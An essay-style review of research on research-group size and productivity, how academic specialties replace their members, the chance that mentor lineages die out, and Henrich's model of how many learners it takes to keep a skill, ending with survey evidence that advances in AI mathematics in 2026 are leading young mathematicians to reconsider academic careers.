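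The advice depends on how good the extra investigators would be. Universities have presumably already hired many of the best candidates, and Cook and colleagues accept that average quality would probably fall. The line also combines all assistants, although each postdoc added about 3.5 papers and each doctoral student only 1.5, so the average overstates the case against hiring another postdoc. Counting papers also leaves out the research training that doctoral students receive.

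Two weaknesses in the data bias the estimate in opposite directions. First, the investigators reported the size of their groups on one day, but the papers came from the previous five years, so a group that had just doubled would look like a large group with a small group's output. Random errors of this kind flatten the slope. To reduce a true b of 1 to 0.57, they would have to make up 43 per cent of the variation in recorded size (in logarithms). That seems too much, but they may account for part of the gap. Second, able investigators attract more students and grants, so some of the 1.9 papers credited to each extra member may be due to the investigator's ability. An extra member would then add even less than the line implies.

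Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that output is directly proportional to size, which would make b equal to 1. Cook and colleagues suggest that Cohen's three datasets were too small to detect the investigator's separate contribution, and they also point to diminishing returns in Germany, France and Mexico. Both sides find that output rises in a straight line with group size, but they differ over whether the line starts at zero or at about ten papers. Cohen found no reliable evidence that any particular size maximises output per head, and the biology data don't suggest one either.

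This also helps explain why University Alliance, which counted mainly principal investigators, found no relation between the size of a university's submission and papers per head. If laboratories are about the same size everywhere, a department with twice as many investigators will publish twice as many papers. Brandt and Schubert (2012), in *Is the university model an organizational necessity?*, argue that universities benefit from having many groups, even though each group has diminishing returns as it grows. They suggest this may be why the typical university consists of many small, loosely connected groups.

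### Larger grants

Funders usually set the size of a grant and let the scientist decide how many people to hire. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 works on whether to concentrate funding on a few people and groups. Nineteen of them compared grant size with research performance. In seventeen of those, larger grants went with worse performance, made no visible difference, or brought diminishing returns above some level. The other two found that performance rose with funding, but did not check whether the rise slowed.

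The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health, Jeremy Berg found that laboratories gained only modestly from funding beyond about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and that output fell above $750,000. Cook and colleagues object that Berg gave no statistical evidence for the fall. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns on basic research diminished only in grants above about $4.5 million. In South Africa, Fedderke and Goldschmidt compared holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who had none, and found that each extra publication from the chair holders cost 22 times as much.

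A tally of seventeen to two makes the evidence look more uniform than it is, because falling output and diminishing returns call for different responses. If output falls as a grant grows, the funder can get more research by cutting the grant. If returns diminish, a larger grant still buys more research, but less for each extra pound. Moving money from large grants to small ones then raises the total if all groups have similar ability, but may not if the best-funded scientists are also the most able. Ten of the 24 studies that tested the effects of funding used simple correlations, which cannot separate the effect of ability from that of money. In Research Professional News, the reviewers called the results "not clear-cut".

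Most of these studies also measure funding instead of the number of people. Only three of those on grants looked at how many people worked on a project. Two found diminishing returns and one found no significant effect. More than half of the 92 works concern the United States or Canada. Nearly half cover medical science, so they are a poor guide to philosophy, or to experiments that need an expensive machine before anyone can start. Supporters of concentrating funding cite such equipment as a reason for large grants, but it affects the minimum funding more than the minimum group size, because a dozen small groups can share one telescope.

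Nick von Tunzelmann and colleagues at SPRU, the University of Sussex's science policy research unit, published an earlier review in 2003. Aagaard and colleagues count it among the works that found little reason to concentrate funding for efficiency, and among those that favour teams of about five to eight people. The average British biology laboratory falls within that range. But Cook and colleagues found that the smallest groups, not those of five to eight, produced the most papers per person, so the range is better understood as a description of teams that do well than as an optimum.

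### More authors on a paper

Authors on a paper are easier to count than members of a laboratory, so studies of team size can be far larger than studies of laboratory size. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) reports that some studies of team size find more citations for larger teams, some find fewer and others find no difference.

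*Faster alone vs. further together* (2026), one of the largest recent studies, covers about 1.5 million papers published in response to crises. Impact rose with the number of authors, but a logarithmic curve fitted the rise better than a straight line or a quadratic. On a logarithmic curve, going from two authors to four adds as much impact as going from 50 to 100. The curve was steeper for some crises than for others, so no single figure for the value of an extra author applies to them all.

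The study measured impact per paper. On a logarithmic curve, impact per author falls once a paper has more than three authors, and perhaps sooner. Dividing by the number of authors is a rough measure, though, because someone listed among a hundred authors may have spent a week on the project, while someone in a pair may have spent two years. Laboratory headcounts have the same problem to a lesser degree, since most members work there for much of the week.

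Citations may also reward a different kind of work from the kind that small teams do best. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each paper by whether later authors cited it instead of the older work it built on. For a given paper, let n₁ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

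D = (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, D is 0.2. D is 1 if all the later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 if they all cite both. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams' papers tended to score higher, while large teams tended to develop recent and already popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people in smaller and larger teams, so it isn't simply due to unusual scientists preferring small teams.

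Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that a paper with a long reference list tends to score lower whatever it contains, because later papers have more chances to cite something on the list, which raises n₂ and n₃. Both reference lists and teams have grown over the decades. When they accounted for this, they found that the link between team size and disruption is very small and becomes positive at about eight authors. The original finding may still hold in some fields, but it is not robust enough to justify funders preferring small teams everywhere.

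*Synergy, not size* (2025) allows the best team size to differ by discipline. It fits a curve in which β measures the benefit of adding people and γ measures how fast the effort of organising them grows. The curve has a best size only where β is greater than γ, as it is in physics, arts, history, philosophy, sociology and political science. This list doesn't follow the usual divide between laboratory and desk subjects, so it is hard to say what practical feature of the work would give only some disciplines a best size.

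### Losing colleagues

Like the British grades, these comparisons don't show whether size improves results or good results lead to growth. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) argues that productivity comes before collaboration. Better evidence comes from events that removed colleagues for reasons unrelated to the work of those who remained.

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years universities had lost 13.6 per cent of their physicists, 13.1 per cent of their chemists and 18.3 per cent of their mathematicians. Some departments lost half their members, while others lost none. Vacancies often stayed open for years, partly because the states did not want to pay both the dismissed professor's pension and a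 successor's salary.

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. The study measured output by papers in leading journals and citations to them, and compared how it changed for scientists who stayed in departments with and without dismissals. In all three subjects, scientists in departments that lost colleagues did not fall behind the others, as they should have if colleagues make one another more productive. Neither the number of colleagues nor their quality had a detectable effect on output.

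The physics estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect of colleagues' quality. Losing a Nobel laureate from an average department would have reduced each remaining physicist's output by at most 0.0017 papers a year, when the average physicist published about 0.5. In chemistry the limit was 0.05 papers, against an average of 1.7. The mathematics data are less conclusive, because losing one of the top twenty researchers could have reduced each colleague's output by up to 0.054 papers a year, about a sixth of the average.

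Waldinger checked several other explanations for why the output of those who stayed did not fall. The result was the same for theoretical physicists and mathematicians, who needed no laboratory, which suggests that gains from taking over dismissed colleagues' laboratories were not hiding a loss. Losing colleagues in the same branch of the subject, who might have mattered most, made no difference either. Heavier teaching cannot explain the result, because it would have reduced output. The journal version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), reaches the same conclusion even for the loss of very high-quality colleagues.

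This result is hard to reconcile with Kenna and Berche's model. German physics departments had about 13 members on average in 1933, well below the model's N_c of about 25 for physics, so under the model each dismissal should have deprived every remaining physicist of a useful contact. The two studies use different measures, since Kenna and Berche relied on British panels' grades of selected work while Waldinger counted papers and citations. Still, the German evidence makes it more likely that recruitment, money or some other advantage of large departments accounts for much of the British slope.

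German professors may have depended little on colleagues in their own departments because they had many contacts elsewhere. They wrote to one another constantly, moved between universities and met at conferences. When Niels Bohr lectured for two weeks at Göttingen in 1922, physicists came from all over Germany and beyond.

### Losing co-authors and teachers

The same dismissals also broke up collaborations, many of them between people at different universities. Waldinger found in the 2009 working paper that losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average physicist's output by about 13 per cent and an average chemist's by 16.5 per cent. Losing a better co-author cost more. The losses came only from recent partnerships, and scientists who had not written with the dismissed colleague in the four years before 1933 showed no decline. (Mathematicians so rarely wrote together that only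 one of those who stayed lost a co-author.)

Scientists who lost a co-author published less even when Waldinger excluded their joint papers, although they now had more time for other projects. This suggests that co-authors also help with work they do not sign. The physicists' output recovered after some years. The estimate for chemists is less secure, because those who lost co-authors seem to have been publishing slightly less each year even before the dismissals.

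Modern life scientists show a similar pattern. Waldinger cites a 2008 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, who used the deaths of prolific scientists in the same way. After a death, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 10 per cent. Co-authors who had worked in the same place as the dead scientist lost no more output than those who had worked elsewhere.

Students had much more to lose from the dismissals than established scientists did. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so they could seldom go on supervising their students. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) traced the careers of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen, the most famous department, lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians.

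Waldinger measured a department's quality by citations to its professors' earlier papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24 per cent. It also raised the student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, against an average of 19 per cent, and lifetime citations by 6.3, against an average of 11.2.

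The effects on students and professors come from the same event in the same subject, so a difference between countries or periods cannot explain the contrast. In an early abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that young researchers depend on their own department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it. An established mathematician whose colleagues had gone could write to others in Hamburg or Zurich, where a student whose supervisor had gone might know nobody.

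The student results concern the quality of the teachers, though, and do not show that a large department trains people better than a small one. Ten departments lost people but rose in average quality, measured by citations. At Aachen, for example, the three mathematicians it lost, out of seven, had fewer citations than the others. The results suggest that one excellent supervisor in a department of four may help a student more than a dozen ordinary ones.

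### When a department or field loses its best people

When scientists leave a department, its total output can fall even if those who remain are no less productive. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital (its scientists and their abilities) reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the same percentage loss of physical capital. Departments recovered from the loss of physical capital, but the fall in output from losing human capital persisted in the long run.

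The loss of star scientists did the most damage, which Waldinger attributes to their ability to attract other successful scientists. A department can therefore suffer for decades after losing a star, even one who had no measurable effect on colleagues' daily output. The German evidence about local colleagues ends in 1938, too early to show the full effect on recruitment.

Colleagues in the same field can also be rivals for jobs and for space in journals. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had long worked largely apart and specialised in different topics, so some American specialties received many newcomers and others hardly any. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Americans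 whose research overlapped with the newcomers' published less afterwards. Some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for this decline, but there was no sign that the total output of American mathematics grew much.

A sudden influx therefore does not necessarily raise output per person, at least if the number of jobs does not grow too. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compares mathematicians who stayed behind after losing collaborators, colleagues in the same place, or competitors on the same topics. Mathematicians benefited from working directly with excellent collaborators, but among those who only studied the same topics, competition had the stronger effect. This agrees with the German evidence that close collaboration matters more than proximity, and it comes from a time when mathematicians could already use email.

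Competition also helps to explain what happens to a field when its leading figure dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each article that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, they used a National Library of Medicine program to find others on closely related topics. One 1998 article on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, for example, had 72 related articles. They treated each cluster as a small subfield, counted the articles that appeared in it each year, and compared it with similar subfields whose stars had survived.

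After a star scientist died, former collaborators published far fewer articles in the star's subfield. Other scientists published 8 per cent more on average, which more than made up for the fall. Many of the new articles came from scientists who had never published in the subfield, and an unusually large share became highly cited. These newcomers were also less likely to cite the star.

Few of the stars had edited journals or sat on the panels that award federal grants, so few could have kept outsiders away by rejecting their work. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a prominent scientist in the scientist's own field. Outsiders still found it difficult to enter fields where the surviving collaborators formed a close network, shared a narrow set of techniques or could influence funding and editorial decisions in favour of insiders.

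Some specialties may not recover from losing their leader, even though the average rise was 8 per cent. American medical schools and their hospitals employed about 150,000 academic staff, so there were always outsiders nearby with suitable training and their own funding. A specialty of thirty people that depends on an unusual skill may have no outsiders able to enter it.

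## How many successors a community must train to replace itself

A specialty that outsiders find hard to enter has to train its own successors, and it shrinks if its replacement number, R, is below 1. R includes only successors who stay in the specialty and become able to train others, so it is usually much smaller than the number of doctorates each researcher supervises.

Suppose the average researcher in a specialty supervises six doctoral students. Four leave research, one moves to a neighbouring subject, and one stays and eventually supervises students. R is then 1, not 6. If two people supervise a student together, each should get half the credit, or the successor will be counted twice. *Network-based indices of individual and collective advising impacts in mathematics*, by Semenov, Veremyev and colleagues, found that about 15 per cent of the people in a genealogy of more than 200,000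 mathematicians had more than one adviser.

### Eight doctorates per professor

In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, applied the idea to American engineering professors by counting the new PhDs each one graduates over a career, and found an average of 7.8. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so 12.8 per cent of graduates can become professors in the United States.

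Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, extended the estimate to 2006–2021. To get R₀, they divided the number of doctorates awarded each year by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by 20, their estimate of career length in years. A department of ten professors that awards four doctorates a year therefore has an R₀ of 8. The average for engineering was 8.1. R₀ rose from 5.4 in 2006 to about 9 in 2014 and then levelled off.

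These figures show that American engineering as a whole has no shortage of graduates. But R₀ counts graduates, so the figures do not show that R, the number of successors, is 8. If the number of posts is fixed, each professor has one successor on average, whether professors typically graduate two students or seventeen.

They are also a poor guide to any one specialty. Suppose that ten of a discipline's hundred professors study an old type of turbine and have no students, while the other ninety graduate nine students each. The discipline's R₀ is about 8, but turbine research will end when the ten retire. The choice of category can also change the figure a great deal. Roy and colleagues calculated an R₀ of 17.3 for environmental engineering, but some universities report their environmental engineers under civil engineering. When they combined the overlapping categories, the figure fell to 6.3.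 They also could not identify people who trained in one field and became professors in another.

A writer in Discover objected that the method assumes every graduate wants to be a professor. If half of them prefer other work, each professor has to train two students to find one willing successor, so an R₀ above 1 need not mean that a field trains too many people. The chance of an academic post also varies between universities. Roy and colleagues note that a fifth of American universities trained nearly 80 per cent of newly hired professors. *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* traced people who earned doctorates at Toronto between 2000 and 2015 and found 26 per cent in tenure-track posts, about twice the share that the American engineering figures imply. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Toronto's covers all subjects.

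Such problems also arise in epidemiology, where Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R₀ depends on the assumptions of the model used to calculate it and is easy to misapply.

### Recruits who do not stay

Counting arrivals and departures can also make a community look healthier than it is. *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, 2022) used the publication records of 3.5 million American researchers. Between 1990 and 2010, about 11 per cent published their last paper each year, and 1.26 newcomers arrived for each person who left. The workforce therefore grew by roughly 0.11 × 0.26, or 2.9 per cent, a year.

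But half of those researchers had published their first paper within the previous five years, and people at that stage were the most likely to leave. Many recruits filled short-term jobs that other recruits had just left. In the health sciences, the fastest-growing field, the share of senior researchers fell. A field can therefore attract more people than it loses without gaining many who will train the next generation.

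In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring R. They counted scientists as surviving in academia only if those scientists trained at least one person within 25 years of graduating. By this measure, survival in chemistry, physics and neuroscience has fallen since the 1970s. They also compared the quarter of students whose mentors had the most other students at around the same time with the quarter whose mentors had the fewest. Among those who graduated in the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40 per cent lower for students from the large groups.

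Students in small groups are more likely to survive, but a large group can still produce more successors. If 45 per cent of students survive in a group of three and 30 per cent survive in a group of ten, the small group produces 1.35 successors on average and the large group produces three. The survivors from large groups also tended to train more students of their own.

Supervisors can also differ sharply in how many successors they have in later generations. *Assessing Individual Intellectual Output in Scientific Research* traces the academic descendants of researchers in Mexico's national system, which recognises active scholars. One senior researcher supervised 26 doctorates. Ten of those graduates belonged to the system, and they had trained four more members, who had trained no further members. Another supervised only 15 doctorates, but eight of those graduates belonged to the system,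 and there were eleven members in the next generation and six in the one after. Some of the youngest members may not have had time to train anyone.

### How a line dies out by chance

R is an average, and a small community can die out by bad luck even if its average is above 1. Mathematicians study this with a branching process, in which each researcher leaves a random number of successors, independently of everyone else. Let p₀ be the probability of leaving no successors, p₁ the probability of leaving one, and so on. A founder's line dies out only if the line of every one of the founder's successors dies out, so the probability of extinction, q, satisfies

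q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. An appendix to *Theory of citing* (2011) explains that it is the only solution if the average number of successors is below 1, so extinction is then certain. Extinction is also certain if the average is exactly 1, unless everyone leaves exactly one successor. If the average is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the probability of extinction.

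Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, with an average of 1.2. A researcher has a 30 per cent chance of leaving no successors, a 36 per cent chance of leaving one and a 34 per cent chance of leaving more. The equation becomes q = e^(1.2(q − 1)), and its smaller solution, about 0.686, is the probability that one founder's line dies out, even though the average researcher more than replaces themselves. The lines of three founders all die out with probability 0.32, and those of ten with probability 0.02.

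If the single founder's line ends, it will probably end early. It has a 0.30 chance of ending in the first generation and a 0.51 chance of ending within three. A line that lasts longer has usually grown large enough to survive one unproductive career.

Even when extinction is certain, it can take a very long time. If R is exactly 1, ten founders still have a 96 per cent chance of having academic descendants after five generations, or about 150 years. If R is 0.5, the chance is 19 per cent. A community of several hundred people with an R slightly below 1 therefore has decades to correct the problem.

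The calculation for ten founders assumes that they succeed or fail independently. If all ten work at one institute, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will close and they will all leave research before training anyone, the probability of extinction rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Hiring more people at the same institute would hardly reduce that probability.

### When a few mentors train almost everyone

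The number of students each researcher trains varies far more than a Poisson distribution allows. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The data fitted a mixture of two groups, averaging 9.8 and 0.47 students per mathematician. These averages changed little over the sixty years, but the share of mathematicians in the prolific group changed much more, with the world wars and the growth of academic funding. This suggests that the supply of successors depends heavily on how many people get the chance to supervise.

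If some people train many more successors than others, the community is more likely to die out, even if the average stays the same. The table compares three distributions of successors per person, each with an R of 1.2. In a geometric distribution, the probability of training a given number of successors falls by a constant factor with each additional successor, so more people have none and more have many than in a Poisson distribution.

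| How successors are distributed | One founder's line dies out | All of three | All of ten | Founders needed for a 95% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Geometric | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 17 |
| One researcher in ten leaves twelve, the rest none | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 | about 87 |

When R is slightly above 1, the chance that one founder's line survives is roughly 2(R − 1)/V, where V is the variance in the number of successors. Doubling the variance roughly halves that chance. In the last row, a community of ten has a 35 per cent chance of containing no prolific mentor, in which case it ends in one generation.

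The model also assumes that the number of students a mentor trains does not affect how many those students go on to train, but Malmgren and colleagues found that it does. Among mathematicians who trained at least ten students, those they trained early in their careers went on to have 29 per cent more students than expected, while those they trained in the last third of their careers had 31 per cent fewer. Semenov and colleagues found almost no overall correlation (0.055) between the number of students an adviser had and the number each of those students went on to have, perhaps because such effects cancel out. A specialty should therefore not rely on the last students of its most famous member to sustain it.

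Academic family trees fit the idea that a few lines come to dominate. Gargiulo, Caen and colleagues (2016), in *The classical origin of modern mathematics*, sorted about 186,500 people into 84 families, and the 24 largest families contained 65 per cent of the people. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium*, traced the mentors of all 64 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Fifty-four of their lineages lead back to the same five Islamic and Byzantine scholars of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

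These trees cannot show how often lines die out, because someone who left no students is less likely to appear in the records. A lineage can also outlast its subject. The medieval scholars have academic descendants today, but those descendants work on problems the scholars would not have recognised.

### Posts and outsiders

A specialty also needs posts for the successors it trains. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* models openings for professors as coming from departures and from growth in the number of posts. If the number of posts does not grow, training more students only increases the number waiting for one.

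A limit on posts removes the safety that a community gains by growing. Suppose a specialty has three posts, and the number of candidates each holder trains follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. Surplus candidates leave, so they cannot make up for a shortfall in a later generation. The specialty is certain to die out eventually, after about twelve generations on average. With more posts, this takes much longer.

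The greater danger is that universities reassign the posts to other subjects. When a turbine expert retires, the university can hire someone who works on batteries instead. R then falls even if the turbine expert trained three excellent candidates.

A community that trains too few successors to replace itself can maintain its size by recruiting outsiders. If m outsiders join in each generation and R is below 1, the community settles at a size of m/(1 − R). With an R of 0.5, thirty outsiders per generation maintain a community of sixty, or one outsider a year if careers last thirty years.

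Outsiders can also arrive faster than new students can finish their training. Between 1998 and 2004, US government funding for the National Institutes of Health rose from about $13.7 billion to $28.1 billion a year. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, scientists with foreign doctorates filled many of the new temporary research jobs. Permanent faculty posts did not increase to match, so few of these jobs led to a position where the holder could train successors.

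Neighbouring subjects are another source of recruits. Gargiulo and colleagues found four clusters of mathematical disciplines (computer science, geometry, analysis and physics) within which students often moved to a different discipline from their adviser's. This movement also takes students away, so a specialty close to a fashionable subject may lose its own students as easily as it finds recruits.

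### A threshold in the replacement number

Replacement has a critical mass only if R falls as the community gets smaller. If R is the same at every size, a small community is still more exposed to bad luck.

Ecologists call a similar pattern the Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish in poisoned water survived longer in groups than alone. In some species, individuals in a small or sparse population reproduce less because they struggle to find mates or defend themselves. If the effect is strong enough, a population below a certain size shrinks even with plenty of food and space.

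Research communities have plausible counterparts to this. A department is less likely to advertise a post in a subject that none of its members knows. If only three laboratories work on a problem and they collaborate with each other, a journal cannot find an independent referee. A workshop may not be worth holding for eight people, and a university may cancel a graduate course that attracts two students a year. Each of these problems makes it harder for a newly trained researcher to build a career in the specialty.

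In an invented example, the average number of successors per researcher is R = 1.5N/(N + 15), where N is the number of active researchers. R is 1.2 in a community of sixty, 1 in a community of thirty and 0.86 in a community of twenty, so the community needs at least thirty researchers to replace itself. If an institute closes and forty of the sixty leave, the community will keep shrinking even if nothing else goes wrong, from twenty researchers to about 17 in the next generation, then 14, then 10.

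The formula also affects whether temporary help is worthwhile. If R is 0.9 at every size, paying for fifteen extra researchers for one generation only delays the decline. If the threshold is thirty, the same fifteen would enlarge a community from twenty to thirty-five, and it could then grow without further support.

The strength of the effect in practice is much less clear. Small communities also have an advantage, because their members face fewer rivals for the posts that exist. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet émigrés arrived in their specialties, so losing rivals might sometimes help those who remain. Malmgren and colleagues found that mathematicians with fewer than three students trained people who went on to have 37 per cent more students than expected. That result concerns individual mentors, not whole specialties, but it is a reason not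 to assume that everything gets worse as numbers fall.

A direct test would measure R in many specialties of different sizes. Genealogies could provide some of the data, since Gargiulo and colleagues assigned a discipline to 88 per cent of their mathematicians. But their categories are as broad as number theory, which contains many specialties. A shrinking specialty may also have a low R because its problems are solved, so a good test would need communities that shrank for some other reason.

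### Numbers from conservation biology

In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer proposed defining a species' minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. He stressed that both figures were a matter of choice. A less cautious target, such as a 95 per cent chance over a century, gives a smaller minimum for the same species.

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested an effective population of 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the genetic variation a species needs to adapt. Effective population size is usually well below the headcount, because some animals leave many offspring and others leave none. The figure of 50 came from the experience of animal breeders, who could tolerate an increase in inbreeding of about 1 per cent per generation. Inbreeding rises by roughly 1/(2Nₑ) per generation, where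 Nₑ is the effective size, which is 1 per cent when Nₑ is 50.

Biologists still disagree about the "50/500 rule". Lochran Traill and colleagues recommended planning for about 5,000 adults. Curtis Flather and colleagues replied in 2011 that estimates differ too much between species, and even between populations of one species, to support any universal figure. Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook argued in 2014 that both of the rule's numbers should be at least doubled.

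None of these numbers applies to researchers, because the rule concerns genetic inbreeding, which does not occur when a student's teachers had the same adviser. Students can learn from several people, and from books by writers who died long ago. A research community can also recruit from other fields, as when a physicist becomes a biologist in mid-career, whereas an animal population cannot recruit from other species. Someone can even revive a dead specialty from its papers, if the papers contain enough of the know-how.

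Shaffer's way of asking the question is more useful, so anyone who names a minimum size for a research community should also say how long the community has to last and what risk of failure is acceptable. Effective size also has a loose counterpart in research communities. If three mentors trained all sixty members of a specialty, the specialty may have only three ways of approaching a problem.

### Young mathematicians reconsider

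Unlike animals, researchers can also foresee a decline and leave before it happens. The expectation of decline can therefore lower R while all the posts, courses and journals still exist. Suppose the average researcher trains six students and 20 per cent of them become successors, so R is 1.2. If poor prospects reduce that share to 15 per cent, R falls to 0.9.

In May 2026 an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70%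 of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

Some respondents feared that universities would pay for AI instead of postdocs. Others thought that AI might increase the demand for mathematicians. One was considering leaving mathematics for AI safety, a field that recruits many of its members from elsewhere. Another worried about training. This respondent's first paper had come from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and that student became a mentor. AI could now do the calculation, so the respondent urged mathematicians to keep giving such projects to students.

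The survey cannot show how many people will leave. It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It counts a fall in someone's chance of staying from 90 to 85 per cent the same as a fall from 90 to 10. Almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and Brandenberger and colleagues stress that opinions are changing quickly.

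Not every departure would lower R. If eight graduates want each post, several can give up and the post will still be filled, although those who remain may not be the ablest. A small specialty with two suitable candidates for its only opening can lose only one and still fill it.

Such sudden changes also happen outside mathematics. After the US government changed its science funding in early 2025, *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had been likely to stay six months earlier.

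The effect on the supply of researchers takes longer to appear. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay on Washington University in St. Louis' website, suggested that graduate enrolment in mathematics might not drop for another five to seven years. The survey suggests that students are reconsidering sooner. American doctorates take a median of 7.3 years from the start of graduate school, according to figures that Boothby and colleagues cite. If fewer students enter in 2027, the shortage of new graduates will appear in about 2034, and a university that then admits more students will wait until the 2040s for them to finish.

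## How many practitioners it takes to keep a skill

A specialty can replace everyone who leaves and still lose its craft if each generation is a little worse than its teachers at the hardest parts of the work. In the best-known model of such losses, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, average skill falls from one generation to the next when the number of learners is below a threshold, N*. This threshold is about 11 for a fairly hard skill and 83 for a harder one. These figures depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to serve as staffing targets. For most specialties, counting the people who can do the rarest essential task is more useful.

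### Learning from the best

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a population in which N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that expert, because they see only some of what the expert does and misunderstand part of it. A few end up more skilled, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

Two numbers describe how hard the skill is to copy. The first, α, is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among the learners. The second, β, measures how much the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N people is then ahead of the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β, which is less than α because the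 long tail pulls the average up. The change in average skill over one generation is the expert's lead minus this shortfall:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Average skill stays level when the lead equals the shortfall, so the threshold is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is three times β, N* is e^2.423, or about 11. If α is five times β, N* is e^4.423, or about 83. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N* by about 2.7.

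| α/β | Chance that one learner surpasses the expert | N* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 4 |
| 3 | 5% | 11 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 83 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 616 |

The middle column shows why the number of learners matters. Only a learner who surpasses the expert can make up for everyone else's losses, and the harder the skill, the more learners are needed to produce one. At the threshold, the chance that at least one learner in a generation surpasses the expert is 43 per cent, whatever the ratio.

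If α is 10 points on some scale of skill and β is 2, average skill falls by about 1.5 points per generation with 40 learners and rises by 1.3 with 160. Better teaching can have the same effect as recruitment. If it reduces α from 10 points to 8, the threshold drops from 83 learners to 31, and the original 40 learners gain half a point per generation. To get the same gain by recruitment alone, the community would need about 109 learners.

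The thresholds also depend on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, the philosopher Krist Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that larger populations still did better, and they consider the difference in magnitude irrelevant in a conceptual model. But the magnitude matters a great deal for estimating how many practitioners a skill needs. If learners' results keep the same average and standard deviation but follow a normal curve, exceptional learners are much rarer, and the threshold rises from 11 to 21 for the easier skill and from 83 to about 2,100 for the harder one.

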